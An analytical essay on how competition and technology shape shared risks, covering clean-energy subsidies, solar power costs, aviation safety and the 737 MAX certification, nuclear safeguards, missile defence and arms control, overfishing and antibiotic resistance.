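A government can change the direction of research by subsidizing clean research. Suppose clean technology is half as productive as dirty technology, and whichever one inventors work on improves by 2 percent a year. If all of them switch to clean technology, it catches up in about 35 years. After that, clean research is more profitable, and the subsidy can end. If the government waits ten years to start the subsidy, dirty technology keeps improving in the meantime, and catching up then takes about 45 years.

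A temporary subsidy is enough only if the environment can withstand the transition and clean and dirty products are close enough substitutes, which means ε must be above 1.5 when α is one-third. If ε is 3, each later doubling of clean productivity eventually halves the output of the dirty product. If ε is 1.2, each doubling eventually raises dirty output by about 15 percent, because a richer economy uses more of both products, and the government would need a permanent limit or tax. Even when a temporary subsidy would be enough, Acemoglu and colleagues recommend adding a carbon tax, because the subsidy gives inventors a reason to change direction while the tax reduces pollution in the meantime.

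Estimates of ε, the elasticity of substitution between clean and dirty energy, are encouraging. In *Substitution between Clean and Dirty Energy Inputs* (2017), Chris Papageorgiou, Marianne Saam and Patrick Schulte put it at about 2 in electricity generation and close to 3 in other industries. But their data come from economies in which clean sources supplied a modest share of energy. Replacing the last gas plants, which run on windless winter nights, is probably much harder than replacing the first ones.

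Prices also seem to influence inventors. Dugoua cites a 2016 study of the car industry by Aghion and colleagues, whose estimates imply that a 10 percent rise in petrol prices increases patents for clean cars by roughly 8 to 10 percent.

### Who made solar power cheap

Solar power is the best example of clean technology catching up. Max Roser's *Why did renewables become so cheap so fast?* (2020) shows that the price of solar panels, adjusted for inflation, fell from about $106 per watt in 1976 to $0.38 in 2019. Each doubling of total installed capacity lowered the price by about 20 percent. The International Renewable Energy Agency, in *Renewable Power Generation Costs in 2024* (2025), finds that electricity from large new solar plants became about 90 percent cheaper between 2010 and 2024, and the cost of battery storage fell by 93 percent.

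Fierce competition among solar companies helped, but for most of this period few customers would have bought their panels at the market price. Bell Labs made the first practical silicon cell in 1954, and the American space programme was an early buyer because satellites needed power at almost any cost. The United States and Japan later paid for research and early rooftop systems. In 2000 Germany guaranteed owners of new solar panels about 51 euro cents per kilowatt-hour for 20 years, many times the price of power from coal. Chinese manufacturers, with support from their own governments, then built huge factories to supply this market.

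The cost of solar modules fell by about 97 percent between 1980 and 2012. *Evaluating the causes of cost reduction in photovoltaic modules* (2018), by Goksin Kavlak, James McNerney and Jessika Trancik, attributes roughly 60 percent of that decline to policies that enlarged the market, and part of the rest to public research. The estimate treats private research, larger factories and learning on the job as results of market growth, and market growth as largely a result of policy. That seems reasonable for these years, but it credits policy with some improvements that companies might have made anyway.

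Solar power would probably have become cheap without subsidies, since satellites, remote telephone masts and pocket calculators already provided a small market, but it would probably have taken decades longer. This conclusion is less certain than the one about ozone, because there is no comparison group for the whole solar industry.

The solar subsidies didn't require a worldwide agreement. German electricity customers paid for a fall in prices that benefited buyers everywhere, much as a single funder can pay for a vaccine. Once solar power is cheaper than the alternatives, a country gains an advantage over its rivals by adopting it, so a remedy like this can spread through a competitive race without a common rule.

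Even so, global emissions have not started to fall. The Global Carbon Project, an international group of scientists, projected in its *Global Carbon Budget 2025* that carbon dioxide emissions from fossil fuels would rise by 1.1 percent in 2025, to a record 38.1 billion tonnes. It estimated that the world could emit only another 170 billion tonnes if it is to keep an even chance of limiting warming to 1.5 °C. That is about four years of emissions at the current rate, including those from deforestation and other land use.

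Cheap clean power has so far mostly met new demand rather than replacing fossil fuels, though this may be changing. According to the energy think tank Ember's *Global Electricity Mid-Year Insights 2025*, solar and wind output rose by slightly more than electricity use in the first half of 2025, and fossil generation fell by a fraction of a percent. But electricity supplies only about a fifth of the energy that people and businesses use. Steelworks, aircraft and gas boilers still burn fuel, and existing coal plants can stay profitable long after new ones stop being worth building.

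Emissions would surely be higher without cheap solar power. But warming depends on the total amount of carbon dioxide in the air, so even if emissions grow more slowly, the danger keeps increasing until they fall almost to zero.

### Aviation: competition under shared safety rules

Airlines have competed hard for decades and many have gone bankrupt, yet flying has become extraordinarily safe. Arnold Barnett and Jan Reig Torra, in *Airline safety: Still getting better?* (2024), calculate the chance that a passenger who boards a commercial flight anywhere in the world will die in an accident or attack:

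| Period | Risk of death per boarding |
|---|---|
| 1968–1977 | 1 in 350,000 |
| 1978–1987 | 1 in 750,000 |
| 1988–1997 | 1 in 1.3 million |
| 1998–2007 | 1 in 2.7 million |
| 2008–2017 | 1 in 7.9 million |
| 2018–2022 | 1 in 13.7 million |

The risk to each airline passenger has halved about every nine years. Passenger numbers grew from about 310 million in 1970 to about 4.5 billion in 2019, doubling about every 13 years. Safety therefore improved faster than the industry grew, and total deaths fell, which is what Weinberg wanted for reactors.

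Commercial flying was exceptionally safe in 2023, and the years since have been worse. The International Air Transport Association counted 72 deaths on board commercial aircraft in 2023 and 244 in 2024. In 2025, two crashes, at Ahmedabad and Washington, killed 305 people on board airliners. With roughly 5 billion boardings, those two crashes alone imply a risk of death of about 1 in 16 million per boarding. A few large accidents determine the figure for any single year, so it is too early to say whether the long improvement has slowed.

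Passengers have good reason to prefer a safe airline, but they can hardly identify one from its record. If each fatal crash kills 100 people, an airline that carries 10 million passengers a year at the average risk for 2018–2022 would have one about every 137 years. An airline twice as dangerous would have one about every 68 years. Both would probably go decades without a fatal crash, so customers couldn't reward the safer one.

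Aviation investigators learn from everybody's accidents. Under an international convention, the country where a plane crashes investigates the cause, and the countries that designed and built the plane can take part. The purpose is to prevent another accident rather than to assign blame. When investigators find a fault, regulators can order every operator of that type of plane to fix it. A crash therefore makes competitors' planes safer too, which would not happen if each airline kept its findings as a trade secret. Pilots in many countries can also report their own mistakes confidentially.

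Certification then makes adoption compulsory. In the late 1960s, the engineer Don Bateman developed a device that warns pilots when they are about to fly into the ground, and some airlines began to install it voluntarily. In December 1974, a TWA jet hit a mountain near Washington, killing all 92 people on board. The American regulator, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), soon required the device on large airliners, which extended it to airlines that had not already bought it.

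The United States deregulated air fares and routes in 1978 but kept its safety rules. Competition became much fiercer, and flying continued to become safer. This suggests that competition need not undermine safety when every competitor has to meet the same standard, though it may still affect safety. *Profitability and Product Quality* (1990), Nancy Rose's study of 35 American airlines from 1957 to 1986, found that less profitable airlines tended to have more accidents, particularly if they were small.

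Flying would probably have become safer even without these rules. Jet engines are more reliable than piston engines and also save airlines money. Crashes are expensive, and pilots risk their own lives. But the improvement would probably have been slower and less even. In the latest period Barnett and Reig Torra studied, the risk in the most dangerous group of countries was 36.5 times as high as in the safest group. Weaker regulation is one likely reason, but these countries also tend to have older planes and poorer airports, so the comparison cannot isolate the effect of the rules. The evidence for this counterfactual is the weakest of the three, because no large country has tried modern aviation without safety regulation.

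### How the 737 MAX got past the checks

In December 2010 Airbus launched the A320neo, a version of its best-selling plane with more efficient engines. The following summer American Airlines, which had been buying only from Boeing, ordered 260 Airbus jets. Boeing had been considering a new plane, but that would have taken years longer, so it decided to put new engines on the 737, a design from the 1960s, and called the result the 737 MAX.

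The new engines were larger and sat further forward, which changed how the plane handled when its nose was high. Boeing added software called MCAS that could push the nose down automatically. The software relied on a single sensor, although the plane had two of that type. If that sensor failed, MCAS could push the nose down repeatedly while the pilots tried to pull it up.

Airlines wanted a plane that their existing 737 pilots could fly without expensive simulator training, and Boeing had promised Southwest Airlines a discount of $1 million per plane if regulators required that training. A report by the Transportation Committee of the US House of Representatives (2020), *The Design, Development and Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX*, describes how Boeing played down the MCAS software to avoid the requirement. The company persuaded the FAA to leave MCAS out of the pilots' manual. It also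 made MCAS far more powerful during development, and key FAA officials did not know about the change. The FAA had delegated much of the certification work to Boeing's own employees.

The safety rules had made this temptation stronger. A manufacturer that changes an old design avoids much of the scrutiny a new plane receives, and regulators require less training if the two versions fly alike. These rules save money and usually make sense, since a familiar plane has advantages. But they meant that Boeing could lose sales by admitting to a new hazard.

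On 29 October 2018 a Lion Air 737 MAX crashed off Indonesia after a sensor failed, killing 189 people. Investigators working through aviation's shared system identified the plane's software as a likely cause within days. In December the FAA estimated that, without a fix, the MAX fleet might have about 15 more fatal crashes over its lifetime. The agency let the planes keep flying while Boeing worked on new software, and on 10 March 2019 an Ethiopian Airlines MAX crashed in much the same way, killing 157.

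China grounded the MAX the next day. The FAA followed on 13 March, after most other major regulators, and kept the plane out of service for 20 months. The revised software compares two sensors, both of which were already on the plane, and can no longer push the nose down repeatedly. Pilots now have to train in a simulator for a failure. None of these changes required a scientific discovery.

The crashes cost Boeing more than $20 billion, so it had a strong commercial reason to prevent them. But that loss was uncertain and years away, while Airbus was already taking its customers.

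## Nuclear weapons: safeguards, missile defence and treaties

In 1942 the physicists planning the first atomic bomb faced an alarming rival, Nazi Germany, and had to consider a risk to everyone on Earth.

### The Trinity test

At a meeting in Berkeley that summer, Edward Teller asked whether the heat of a nuclear explosion could fuse nitrogen in the air and start a reaction that would burn through the whole atmosphere. Hans Bethe soon calculated that it could not, because the hot gas would lose energy faster than fusion supplied it. Robert Oppenheimer still travelled to Michigan to discuss the question with Arthur Compton, who led the research.

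Compton later wrote that it would have been better to accept Nazi slavery than to risk ending mankind. But according to a 1959 interview, he was prepared to go ahead if the chance of that was below about three in a million. Bethe rejected this account and said the reaction was simply impossible. Nobody had asked the world's 2.3 billion people to accept a three-in-a-million risk, which amounts to nearly 7,000 expected deaths.

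The Trinity test took place in New Mexico on 16 July 1945, ten weeks after Germany surrendered. Fear of a German bomb therefore explains why the physicists were willing to consider such a risk in 1942, but not why they went ahead in 1945. The United States was still at war with Japan, and the project had enough momentum to continue without the German threat.

Teller and two colleagues wrote a fuller analysis in 1946, a year after the test. They concluded that it was unreasonable to expect the reaction to spread, but recommended further work because the argument was complicated and had little experimental support. They were right about the atmosphere, but in 1954 American designers misjudged how one form of lithium would react in a hydrogen bomb called Castle Bravo, which yielded 15 megatons instead of the expected 6 or so. Its fallout sickened Marshall Islanders and the crew of a Japanese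 fishing boat.

### Locks and safer warheads

Wiesner and York were writing about deliberate attack when they said that the arms race had no technical solution. Engineers have had much more success preventing accidents and unauthorized use.

The core of a typical warhead is surrounded by high explosive, which has to detonate evenly to produce a full nuclear explosion. In a crash or fire, the explosive may go off at a single point. American designers therefore had to make warheads "one-point safe", meaning that such an accident has no more than a one in a million chance of producing a nuclear yield above 4 pounds of TNT. Bombers carrying nuclear weapons crashed at Palomares in Spain in 1966 and near Thule in Greenland in 1968. The high explosive in six bombs went off and scattered plutonium, but there was no nuclear explosion.

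In an earlier, less reassuring accident in 1961, a bomber broke up over North Carolina, and one of its two hydrogen bombs went through most of the steps needed to arm it. A government engineer later concluded that a single low-voltage switch had prevented a disaster.

Permissive action links are coded locks that stop anyone without the code from arming a nuclear weapon. They address a different danger, unauthorised use by a rogue officer, a thief or an ally. President Kennedy ordered them for American nuclear weapons in Europe in 1962, after members of Congress found very lightly guarded weapons on allied aircraft. American officials soon described the locks in public, partly hoping that the Soviet Union would copy them, and it did develop its own.

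These devices spread without a treaty because they protect their owner and rivals have no reason to defeat them, since neither superpower wanted the other's bombs to go off by accident. But the armed forces were slower to adopt safeguards that made weapons less ready or less powerful. For a long time, the US Navy did not put such locks on its submarine missiles, because a submarine out of contact might never receive the code. Its Trident warheads also lack the explosive that best resists fire and impact, which is heavier and would have reduced the missile's range or the number of warheads it could carry.

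Safeguards also brought new dangers. The bomber that crashed near Thule had been flying there so that its crew could check whether the base's missile-warning radar was still standing if communications failed. The political scientist Scott Sagan, in *The Limits of Safety* (1993), points out that if the plane had hit the radar or its bombs had exploded, commanders might have thought a Soviet attack had begun. Locks may also have encouraged the United States to keep more weapons abroad, but this is harder to establish. It had about 7,000 in Europe by the early 1970s, and might well have sent them there without locks.

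### Forces that can survive an attack

In the 1950s most American nuclear weapons were on bombers at a limited number of bases. A country that could lose its weapons in a surprise attack has a reason to use them first, and its rival knows this. Missile submarines, which the United States began sending on patrol in 1960, removed much of this incentive. They are very hard to find, so a leader can wait to see whether an attack is real and still retaliate.

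The ability to retaliate after being attacked is called a second-strike capability. It is an unusual remedy because both sides can be safer when both have it. It makes a deliberate first strike less attractive, but does not reduce the number of people who would die in a war.

Rivals copied the submarines and looked for ways to threaten each other's forces. *World nuclear forces* (Kristensen and Korda, 2026) suggests that the wish for a secure second-strike capability is perhaps the most important reason all nine nuclear-armed states keep modernizing their arsenals. Each tries to offset improvements in its adversaries' weapons and defences, so what one country regards as a safeguard can look like a threat to another. Submarines can also be threatening if they patrol close enough to a rival's coast for their missiles to arrive much sooner than land-based ones.

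Keeping submarines at sea also strains their crews. Delays to Britain's new submarines have stretched patrols from 60–70 days in the 1970s to 150–200 days in recent years. Kristensen and Korda say the longer patrols may have contributed to operating errors and accidents.

Strategists also worry about the stability–instability paradox, in which two sides that don't expect a nuclear war may feel freer to fight smaller ones. This is a form of risk compensation. In May 2025 India used conventional weapons to attack Pakistani air and missile bases that probably had nuclear roles. The attack supports the worry about smaller wars, but both countries deliberately kept the conflict from escalating, which shows that nuclear weapons can also make governments careful.

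Missiles in fixed silos are easier to target than submarines, so Russia and the United States keep many of these missiles ready to launch within minutes, before incoming warheads can destroy them. In January 2026, between 2,100 and 2,200 warheads worldwide were on high alert. Leaders who might launch on warning of an attack depend on that warning being correct.

### Three false alarms

On 9 November 1979, screens at the North American air defence command showed a massive Soviet missile attack. Fighters took off, and the president's airborne command post took off without him. Officers checked the satellites and radars directly and found no missiles. Data from a training exercise had entered the live system.

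The following June, a faulty 46-cent computer chip made the screens show changing numbers of incoming missiles, and bomber crews started their engines.

In September 1983, at a tense time in the Cold War, a new Soviet satellite system reported that the United States had launched five missiles. Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty, thought a real attack would involve far more missiles, so he reported a malfunction. Sunlight reflecting off clouds had caused the false alarm. Petrov did not have the authority to launch anything, and his superiors might also have doubted the warning, so the common claim that he prevented a nuclear war may be overstated.

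In all three cases the danger came from equipment meant to make the country safer. Second sources of information and sceptical officers caught the mistakes, which is some evidence that the wider system worked, but three successes are too few to show how well. If each alarm had carried a one in three chance of leading to war, there would still have been about a 30 percent chance of avoiding war all three times.

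The long absence of nuclear war is also limited evidence. It makes an average risk of 5 percent a year very unlikely, but it is compatible with 1 percent a year, which would be unacceptable in almost any other activity. Survivorship bias matters less here than with human extinction, because most possible nuclear wars would have left people to record them. But we still cannot tell from the record how much was due to luck.

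### How warheads and interceptors drive each other upward

In the 1970s both superpowers put multiple independently targetable re-entry vehicles (MIRVs) on their missiles. MIRVs let one missile carry several warheads, each aimed at a different target. American engineers developed them partly to get through the missile defences the Soviet Union was building around Moscow.

MIRVs also changed who would gain from striking first, as an invented example shows. Two countries each have 100 missiles in silos, and a warhead aimed at a silo has an 80 percent chance of destroying the missile inside. One country attacks the other's silos:

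| | One warhead per missile | Five warheads per missile |
|---|---|---|
| Missiles the attacker fires | 100 | 40 |
| Warheads aimed at each silo | 1 | 2 |
| Missiles the victim loses | 80 | 96 |
| Warheads the victim has left | 20 | 20 |
| Warheads the attacker has left | 0 | 300 |

If each missile carries one warhead, the attacker destroys 0.8 missiles for each one it fires and uses up its whole arsenal. If each carries five, it destroys 2.4 missiles for each one it fires and keeps most of its arsenal, which gives both countries a reason to launch first in a crisis.

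The attacker might also have 100 interceptors, each with an even chance of stopping a warhead. In a full attack by 500 warheads, about 450 would still get through. But if the attacker strikes first, it faces only the 20 warheads its victim has left, so it can fire five interceptors at each. On average, fewer than one warhead would get through.

An interceptor system that cannot protect a country from a surprise attack may therefore still protect it from retaliation, and its rival has to plan for that. To get 20 warheads through, the rival must have 60 left after a first strike instead of 20. If it triples the number of warheads on each missile to 15, it can hit every silo in the first country twice with only 14 missiles. The first country then has more to fear from a first strike, so it wants more warheads and interceptors too.

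This reasoning lay behind the Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty of 1972, which limited each superpower to two defensive sites with 100 interceptors each. The two countries later reduced the limit to one site each. The United States completed its site in North Dakota in 1975 and shut it down within months, while the Soviet Union kept its system around Moscow.

The Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty came too late to prevent MIRVs (missiles carrying several independently targeted warheads), and a companion agreement limited launchers rather than warheads. The number of American strategic warheads roughly doubled during the 1970s, even though there was hardly any missile defence to overcome. The treaty removed one reason to build more warheads, but many others remained. It also left both the United States and the Soviet Union exposed to a single missile launched by accident, which supporters of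 missile defence reasonably considered a serious drawback.

The United States left the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty in June 2002, mainly because it wanted defences against smaller countries such as North Korea. The next day Russia abandoned START II, which would have banned land-based missiles with multiple warheads. In 2018 President Putin presented several new weapons as answers to American missile defence, including a nuclear-powered cruise missile and a nuclear-armed torpedo. Development has been slow. Kristensen and Korda report that Russia tested the cruise missile over a claimed 14,000 kilometres in October 2025, after several catastrophic failures, and that its new heavy missile, the Sarmat, is more than eight years behind schedule.

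This largely supports Wiesner and York's prediction that each side would keep finding answers to the other's defences. But countries do not always add warheads when they can. China had the technology for MIRVs in the early 1980s but did not deploy any until 2014. By that year, the United States had reduced its land-based missiles to one warhead each, even though START II had never come into force.

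### Golden Dome

In January 2025 President Trump ordered a system, now called Golden Dome, to defend the whole United States against every kind of missile attack, including attacks by Russia and China. The Pentagon has not published a full design, so the Congressional Budget Office (CBO) estimated the cost of a notional system that would roughly meet the order's requirements. CBO's *Potential Costs of a National Missile Defense System* (2026) puts that cost at $1.2 trillion over 20 years. General Michael Guetlein, who heads the programme, estimates that Golden Dome will cost about $185 billion through 2035, but his estimate is for a different system.

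Even CBO's version of Golden Dome could not do everything the order calls for. It could defend against an attack by a country such as North Korea, but a full-scale attack by a major power would overwhelm it, according to Federal News Network's *CBO estimates Golden Dome could cost $1.2 trillion over 20 years* (2026).

Most of the money for Golden Dome would go on interceptors in orbit, which would try to hit missiles in the first three to five minutes of flight. At any moment, most of these satellites would be over the wrong part of the world, so CBO assumed that engaging ten missiles launched almost together would take 7,800 of them, according to *CBO Estimates Golden Dome at $1.2 Trillion, Space-Based Interceptors Biggest Cost* (2026). The War Zone's *7,800 Interceptors In Space At Core Of $1.2 Trillion Golden Dome Cost* puts the cost of this layer at $743 billion.

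That is 780 satellites and about $74 billion for each missile in the attack. Even America's new Sentinel missiles, which have a reputation for being expensive, should cost a little over $200 million each, based on a programme cost of about $141 billion for more than 600 missiles and their silos. A rival could therefore build more than 300 missiles for what it costs to engage one. The comparison is rough, because the same satellites could also engage missiles launched later or from elsewhere. But an attacker chooses when and where to launch, so it can concentrate its missiles.

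The rival could also build faster missiles instead of more of them. The American Physical Society estimates that stopping one older missile could take hundreds of orbiting interceptors, while stopping one solid-fuelled missile could take at least 1,600, because it burns out sooner and gives the interceptors less time to reach it (cited in Wilkins, 2026, *There's Not Enough Money in the World for Trump's Golden Dome*).

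The history of missile defence is not encouraging either. The United States has spent more than $500 billion on it over about seven decades. War on the Rocks' *Golden Dome Is Technologically and Financially Infeasible* argues that none of the resulting systems has proved able to stop even one long-range missile under the conditions likely in a nuclear attack.

A more limited defence is easier to justify. El Cronista's *Golden Dome's first mission by 2028* describes a first phase that would mostly connect existing systems, to deter an attack by a smaller country or a surprise strike on America's leaders. Some experts also want protection against an accidental launch or a "ragged retaliation", meaning whatever a rival could still fire after being attacked. Protection against accidents would benefit everyone, but the ability to stop a ragged retaliation makes a first strike more attractive.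 Russian and Chinese planners cannot easily tell which purpose an interceptor serves.

Cost may limit the programme before diplomacy does. Guetlein has said he will not put the orbiting interceptors into production if they prove unaffordable. Adevărul's *De ce scutul antirachetă „Golden Dome" al lui Trump riscă să aibă* reports that Democrats, who take control of Congress in January 2027, also doubt the project is worth the money.

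### Why the arsenals shrank

The world had about 70,000 nuclear warheads in 1986, according to estimates by the Federation of American Scientists. In January 2026 it had 12,187, about 83 percent fewer.

Technology accounts for some of the early reductions. The American stockpile peaked at about 31,000 in 1967 and fell by roughly a quarter over the next 20 years, before any treaty required a cut. More accurate missiles could destroy the same targets with fewer and smaller warheads, and the armed forces retired many nuclear weapons meant for shooting down aircraft. But the Soviet stockpile grew by more than the American one shrank, so the world total kept rising.

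The large fall in nuclear arsenals came after Mikhail Gorbachev took power and the Cold War ended. A 1987 treaty abolished a class of missiles, and the 1991 START treaty limited long-range weapons. That autumn, Gorbachev and President George H. W. Bush announced that they would withdraw most of their short-range nuclear weapons, without a treaty or inspections. The collapse of the Soviet Union then left Russia without the money, or much reason, to keep so many weapons.

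Political change was probably the main cause of the cuts. In 1983 both sides already had satellites that could count each other's silos, and their negotiators had been discussing deep cuts, yet the talks collapsed. Treaties mattered too, although none required either country to dismantle its warheads. They limited missiles and bombers and provided for inspections, so each side could cut its forces without trusting the other. Technology helped with this, since satellites made cheating easier to detect.

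The decline in the total number of nuclear warheads has almost stopped, and continues only because Russia and the United States are dismantling retired ones. The number in military stockpiles rose by about 130 in 2025, to 9,745, and the number deployed on missiles and aircraft rose by about 100, to 4,012. SIPRI, the Stockholm peace research institute that publishes these estimates, expects the total to start rising in the coming years (*Increasing focus on nuclear weapons amid heightened escalation risks*, 2026).

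### After New START

The last treaty limiting American and Russian nuclear forces, New START, expired on 5 February 2026. It had allowed each country 1,550 deployed warheads on 700 deployed missiles and bombers. Inspections stopped in 2020 because of the pandemic and never resumed, and Russia suspended its participation in 2023, though both countries said they were still respecting the limits.

Putin offered to keep to those limits for another year if the United States did the same. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Kremlin says Russia and U.S. agree quick arms talks needed* (2026), Trump ignored the offer and wanted a new treaty that included China. China refuses to join because its arsenal is much smaller. Fox News' *No limits, no inspections* (2026) reports that Russia says a wider treaty should cover Britain and France. Adding competitors makes a common rule harder to agree on, but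 leaving them out gives the others a reason to reject it.

China now has about 620 warheads and is adding to them faster than any other country. Even if it passes 1,000 by 2030, it will have only about a quarter as many as Russia or the United States has in its stockpile today. But American advocates of a larger arsenal already cite China's expansion as a reason to put more warheads on existing missiles, and SIPRI expects Russia to load more warheads onto its missiles as it modernizes them. Adding warheads to missiles is a quick way to expand an arsenal, and in the example above it made a first strike more attractive.

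The countries also know less about each other's forces. The treaty's data exchanges no longer provide official figures, and Britain and France have decided to stop publishing the size of their arsenals. A government that does not know what weapons its rivals have may plan for the worst.

In September the Kremlin's spokesman said that talks on a replacement should have begun "yesterday" (DeCamp, 2026, *Kremlin Says US-Russia Arms Control Talks Should Have Started 'Yesterday'*). On 19 November Trump, Putin and Xi Jinping met in Shenzhen and reaffirmed that "a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought". The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026) reports that they promised a dialogue on nuclear risks but set no date and announced no arms-control talks. Putin said afterwards that nobody would be forced to comply with the declaration.

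## Fishing and antibiotics: technical gains used up by competition

Nine governments control the world's nuclear weapons, but millions of people catch fish or use antibiotics. In both activities, technology improved for decades while a shared resource declined. That resource is the stock of wild fish in the first case and the susceptibility of bacteria to antibiotics in the second.

### How boats became better at catching fish

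Skippers once found fish mostly by experience and by watching seabirds. Sonar now shows them where the shoals are, and satellite positioning lets them return to the exact spot. More powerful engines tow larger nets. Synthetic lines break less often than hemp and are harder for fish to see.

Hoyle (2024), in *Effort creep in longline and purse seine CPUE*, describes how such gains add up. In an Australian prawn fishery, satellite positioning raised a trawler's fishing power (its ability to catch fish compared with a standard boat) by 4 percent. Adding a plotter raised the gain to 7 percent in the first year and 12 percent by the third, as the crew learned to use it. In the 1950s, better radio roughly doubled the fishing power of Japanese purse seiners (boats that encircle a shoal with a net), because crews could tell each other where the fish were.

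In 2019 Deng Palomares and Daniel Pauly reviewed 51 estimates of how fast fishing power grows. The average was about 2 percent a year, according to their employer, the University of British Columbia. Short studies tend to give higher rates, because researchers often publish them when an important new device arrives. Long studies tend to miss small improvements to existing boats. The formula that Palomares and Pauly fitted to the estimates gives a rate of about 2.4 percent a year over 30 years.

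*Technological development in fisheries management* gives a different average, 3.2 percent. *A database of mapped global fishing activity 1950–2017* gives 1.4 percent for industrial fleets and 5 percent for small-scale ones. The table applies these rates to a fleet of 100 boats over 30 years.

| Yearly growth in fishing power | The 100 boats now fish like | Boats needed to match the original fleet |
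|---|---|---|
| 1.4% | 152 | 66 |
| 2% | 181 | 55 |
| 3.2% | 257 | 39 |
| 5% | 432 | 23 |

At 2 percent, fishing power would grow by 81 percent even if the government froze the size of its fleet. To keep fishing power constant, the government would have to retire 45 of the 100 boats.

The world's fleet was not frozen, of course. It grew from 1.7 million vessels in 1950 to 3.7 million in 2015, according to Rousseau, Watson and colleagues (2019), in *Evolution of global marine fishing fleets and the response of fished resources*. If each boat's fishing power also grew by 2 percent a year, the fleet's total power rose nearly eightfold. (This is a crude sum, since boats differ enormously in size.)

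### Why better equipment can leave everyone with less fish

Better equipment makes fishing more profitable, which attracts more boats. *A coupled human-Earth model perspective on long-term trends* identifies this as one of two ways technical progress drove the growth of catches in the twentieth century. The other is that each boat caught more.

Suppose a day's fishing costs a boat $1,000 and fish sells for $2 a kilogram. Boats keep joining as long as each can catch more than 500 kilograms a day, and the catch falls to that level when the stock is down to 40,000 tonnes. If every boat then buys sonar that doubles its catch from any given stock, fishing becomes profitable again, and more boats join until the stock has fallen to 20,000 tonnes and each boat is back to 500 kilograms a day.

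The smaller stock also produces fewer young fish. In the standard textbook model, growth is proportional to N × (1 − N/K), where N is the stock and K is the most the sea can support. If K is 100,000 tonnes, halving the stock from 40,000 to 20,000 cuts yearly growth by a third, for example from 9,600 tonnes to 6,400. The fleet has twice the catching power, lands a third less fish, and still makes no profit. Each skipper had to buy sonar to stay in business, for the same reason that Hardin's herdsmen kept adding cattle.

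A catch limit reverses the effect of the sonar. If the boats may take only 9,600 tonnes a year, the stock stays at 40,000 tonnes. The boats need 9,600 days at sea instead of 19,200, which saves them $9.6 million a year.

Real fisheries have not declined as far as in the bad version of this example. But the world's wild catch has stayed between 86 and 94 million tonnes a year since the late 1980s, even though equipment kept improving. Hoyle cites an estimate that the world's fleets caught less for their engine power and time at sea in 2012 than in 1950, so better gear had not made up for the loss of fish.

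The UN Food and Agriculture Organization (FAO) reported in June 2026 that 37.6 percent of the fish stocks it assesses are overfished, according to Mongabay's *Aquatic animal and terrestrial meat trades now almost on par* (2026). The FAO's figure for 1974 was about 10 percent. Its review a year earlier gave 35.5 percent, as World Fishing reported, but the new report uses a different method and covers more stocks, according to MSC (2026), which certifies sustainable fisheries. The rise since 1974 is therefore better established than the latest increase. By weight, however, 72.6 percent of the assessed catch comes from stocks that are not overfished.

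Fish farming is the best evidence from fishing for the view that technology can overcome the risks of competition. Farms now produce more than 100 million tonnes of aquatic animals a year, which is more than the wild catch. They have allowed people to eat more fish while wild catches stayed flat, and wild stocks would probably be under greater pressure without them. But farmed salmon and shrimp often eat feed made from wild fish, and the share of wild stocks that are overfished kept rising while fish farming grew.

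Better equipment can also hide the decline. Scientists often estimate how many fish there are from how much a boat catches in a day, so if a boat's fishing power doubles while the stock halves, the daily catch stays the same and the stock appears stable. This seems to have happened with lobsters in Norway. Fishers switched to a better trap in the 1980s, and catch rates looked stable for decades afterwards. *Technological creep masks continued decline in a lobster (Homarus gammarus) fishery* finds that catch rates fell substantially when adjusted for the better trap.

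### Recovery under catch limits

Many fisheries have nevertheless recovered. Hilborn, Amoroso and colleagues (2020), in *Effective fisheries management instrumental in improving fish stock status*, collected data on stocks that scientists regularly assess, which supply about half of the world's marine catch. On average, these stocks were growing and had reached the size managers aim for. In regions with less developed management, boats caught about three times the share of the fish each year, and stocks were half as abundant as the assessed ones.

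The management was simple. Scientists estimated how many fish there were and how many of them boats could catch without shrinking the stock, and governments set and enforced catch limits. Sustainable Fisheries UW's *Fish populations around the world are improving* (2020) dates the change to 1996 in the United States, 1997 in Japan and 2002 in the European Union, after several famous fisheries had collapsed.

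Well-managed regions are also richer than badly managed ones, so comparing them cannot prove that management made the difference. Frank and Oremus (2025), in *Regulating Biological Resources*, provide a better test. Under a 1996 American law, once a stock falls below a set threshold, often half the size that gives the largest sustainable catch, managers must cut catches until it recovers, with a normal deadline of ten years. The European Union had no similar requirement until 2013, so Frank and Oremus compared depleted stocks in the two places. The American stocks grew by 52 percent relative to the European ones, and catches and revenue returned to their earlier levels or higher.

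That study is a working paper, but its results agree with the broader evidence. It also finds that recovery was stronger where fishers kept to the limits, and that some boats moved to healthier stocks nearby. American seafood imports also rose, so some of the fishing pressure may have moved to other countries' waters.

Some researchers doubt that the assessed stocks have recovered. Britten, Duarte and Worm (2021), in *Recovery of assessed global fish stocks remains uncertain*, averaged the data in ten ways and found no recovery yet in four of them. Up to 48 percent of individual stocks were still below target. The average reflects food supply better if large stocks get more weight, and marine biodiversity better if every stock counts equally. But Britten and colleagues also found that fishing pressure is falling in most assessed stocks.

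Many fisheries also have no such management. India, Indonesia and China account for 30 to 40 percent of the world's catch, and scientists assess hardly any of it, according to the University of Washington. Over half the stocks off northwest Africa are overfished, compared with under 15 percent off the Pacific coast of the United States and Canada (Science Africa reports both figures from the FAO's 2025 review). Governments can afford to monitor valuable fish such as tuna, but monitoring a cheap fish such as sardinella could cost more than the fishery can support.

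The kind of limit matters too. A limit on days at sea gets weaker as boats improve, so managers would have to tighten it by about 2 percent a year to keep fishing pressure constant. A limit on the total catch avoids this problem if scientists count the fish correctly, but boats may then race each other for a share of the catch. By the early 1990s, Alaska's halibut fleet caught its yearly limit so fast that the season lasted only two or three days. In 1995 the government gave each owner a fixed share of the catch. Owners no longer needed to hurry, and the season lengthened to about eight months.

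Technology also helps regulators. Satellites can track fishing boats across the high seas, and onboard cameras can record what they catch. But some crews switch off their transponders, and others use the same tracking data to see where their competitors are finding fish.

### How antibiotics lose their effect

With fishing, the technology makes the harmful activity more powerful. An antibiotic is itself the remedy, and people wear it out by using it.

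Suppose an infection contains a billion bacteria, ten of which have a mutation that protects them from an antibiotic. The drug kills nearly all the others. If the ten survivors double every hour, there could be a billion of them again in about 27 hours, although the patient's immune system usually clears them first. Bacteria can also pass resistance to each other, even between species, on small loops of DNA called plasmids. One plasmid may carry protection against several drugs, so using one drug can spread resistance to others. Resistant bacteria spread between people in hospitals, and through food, sewage and international travel.

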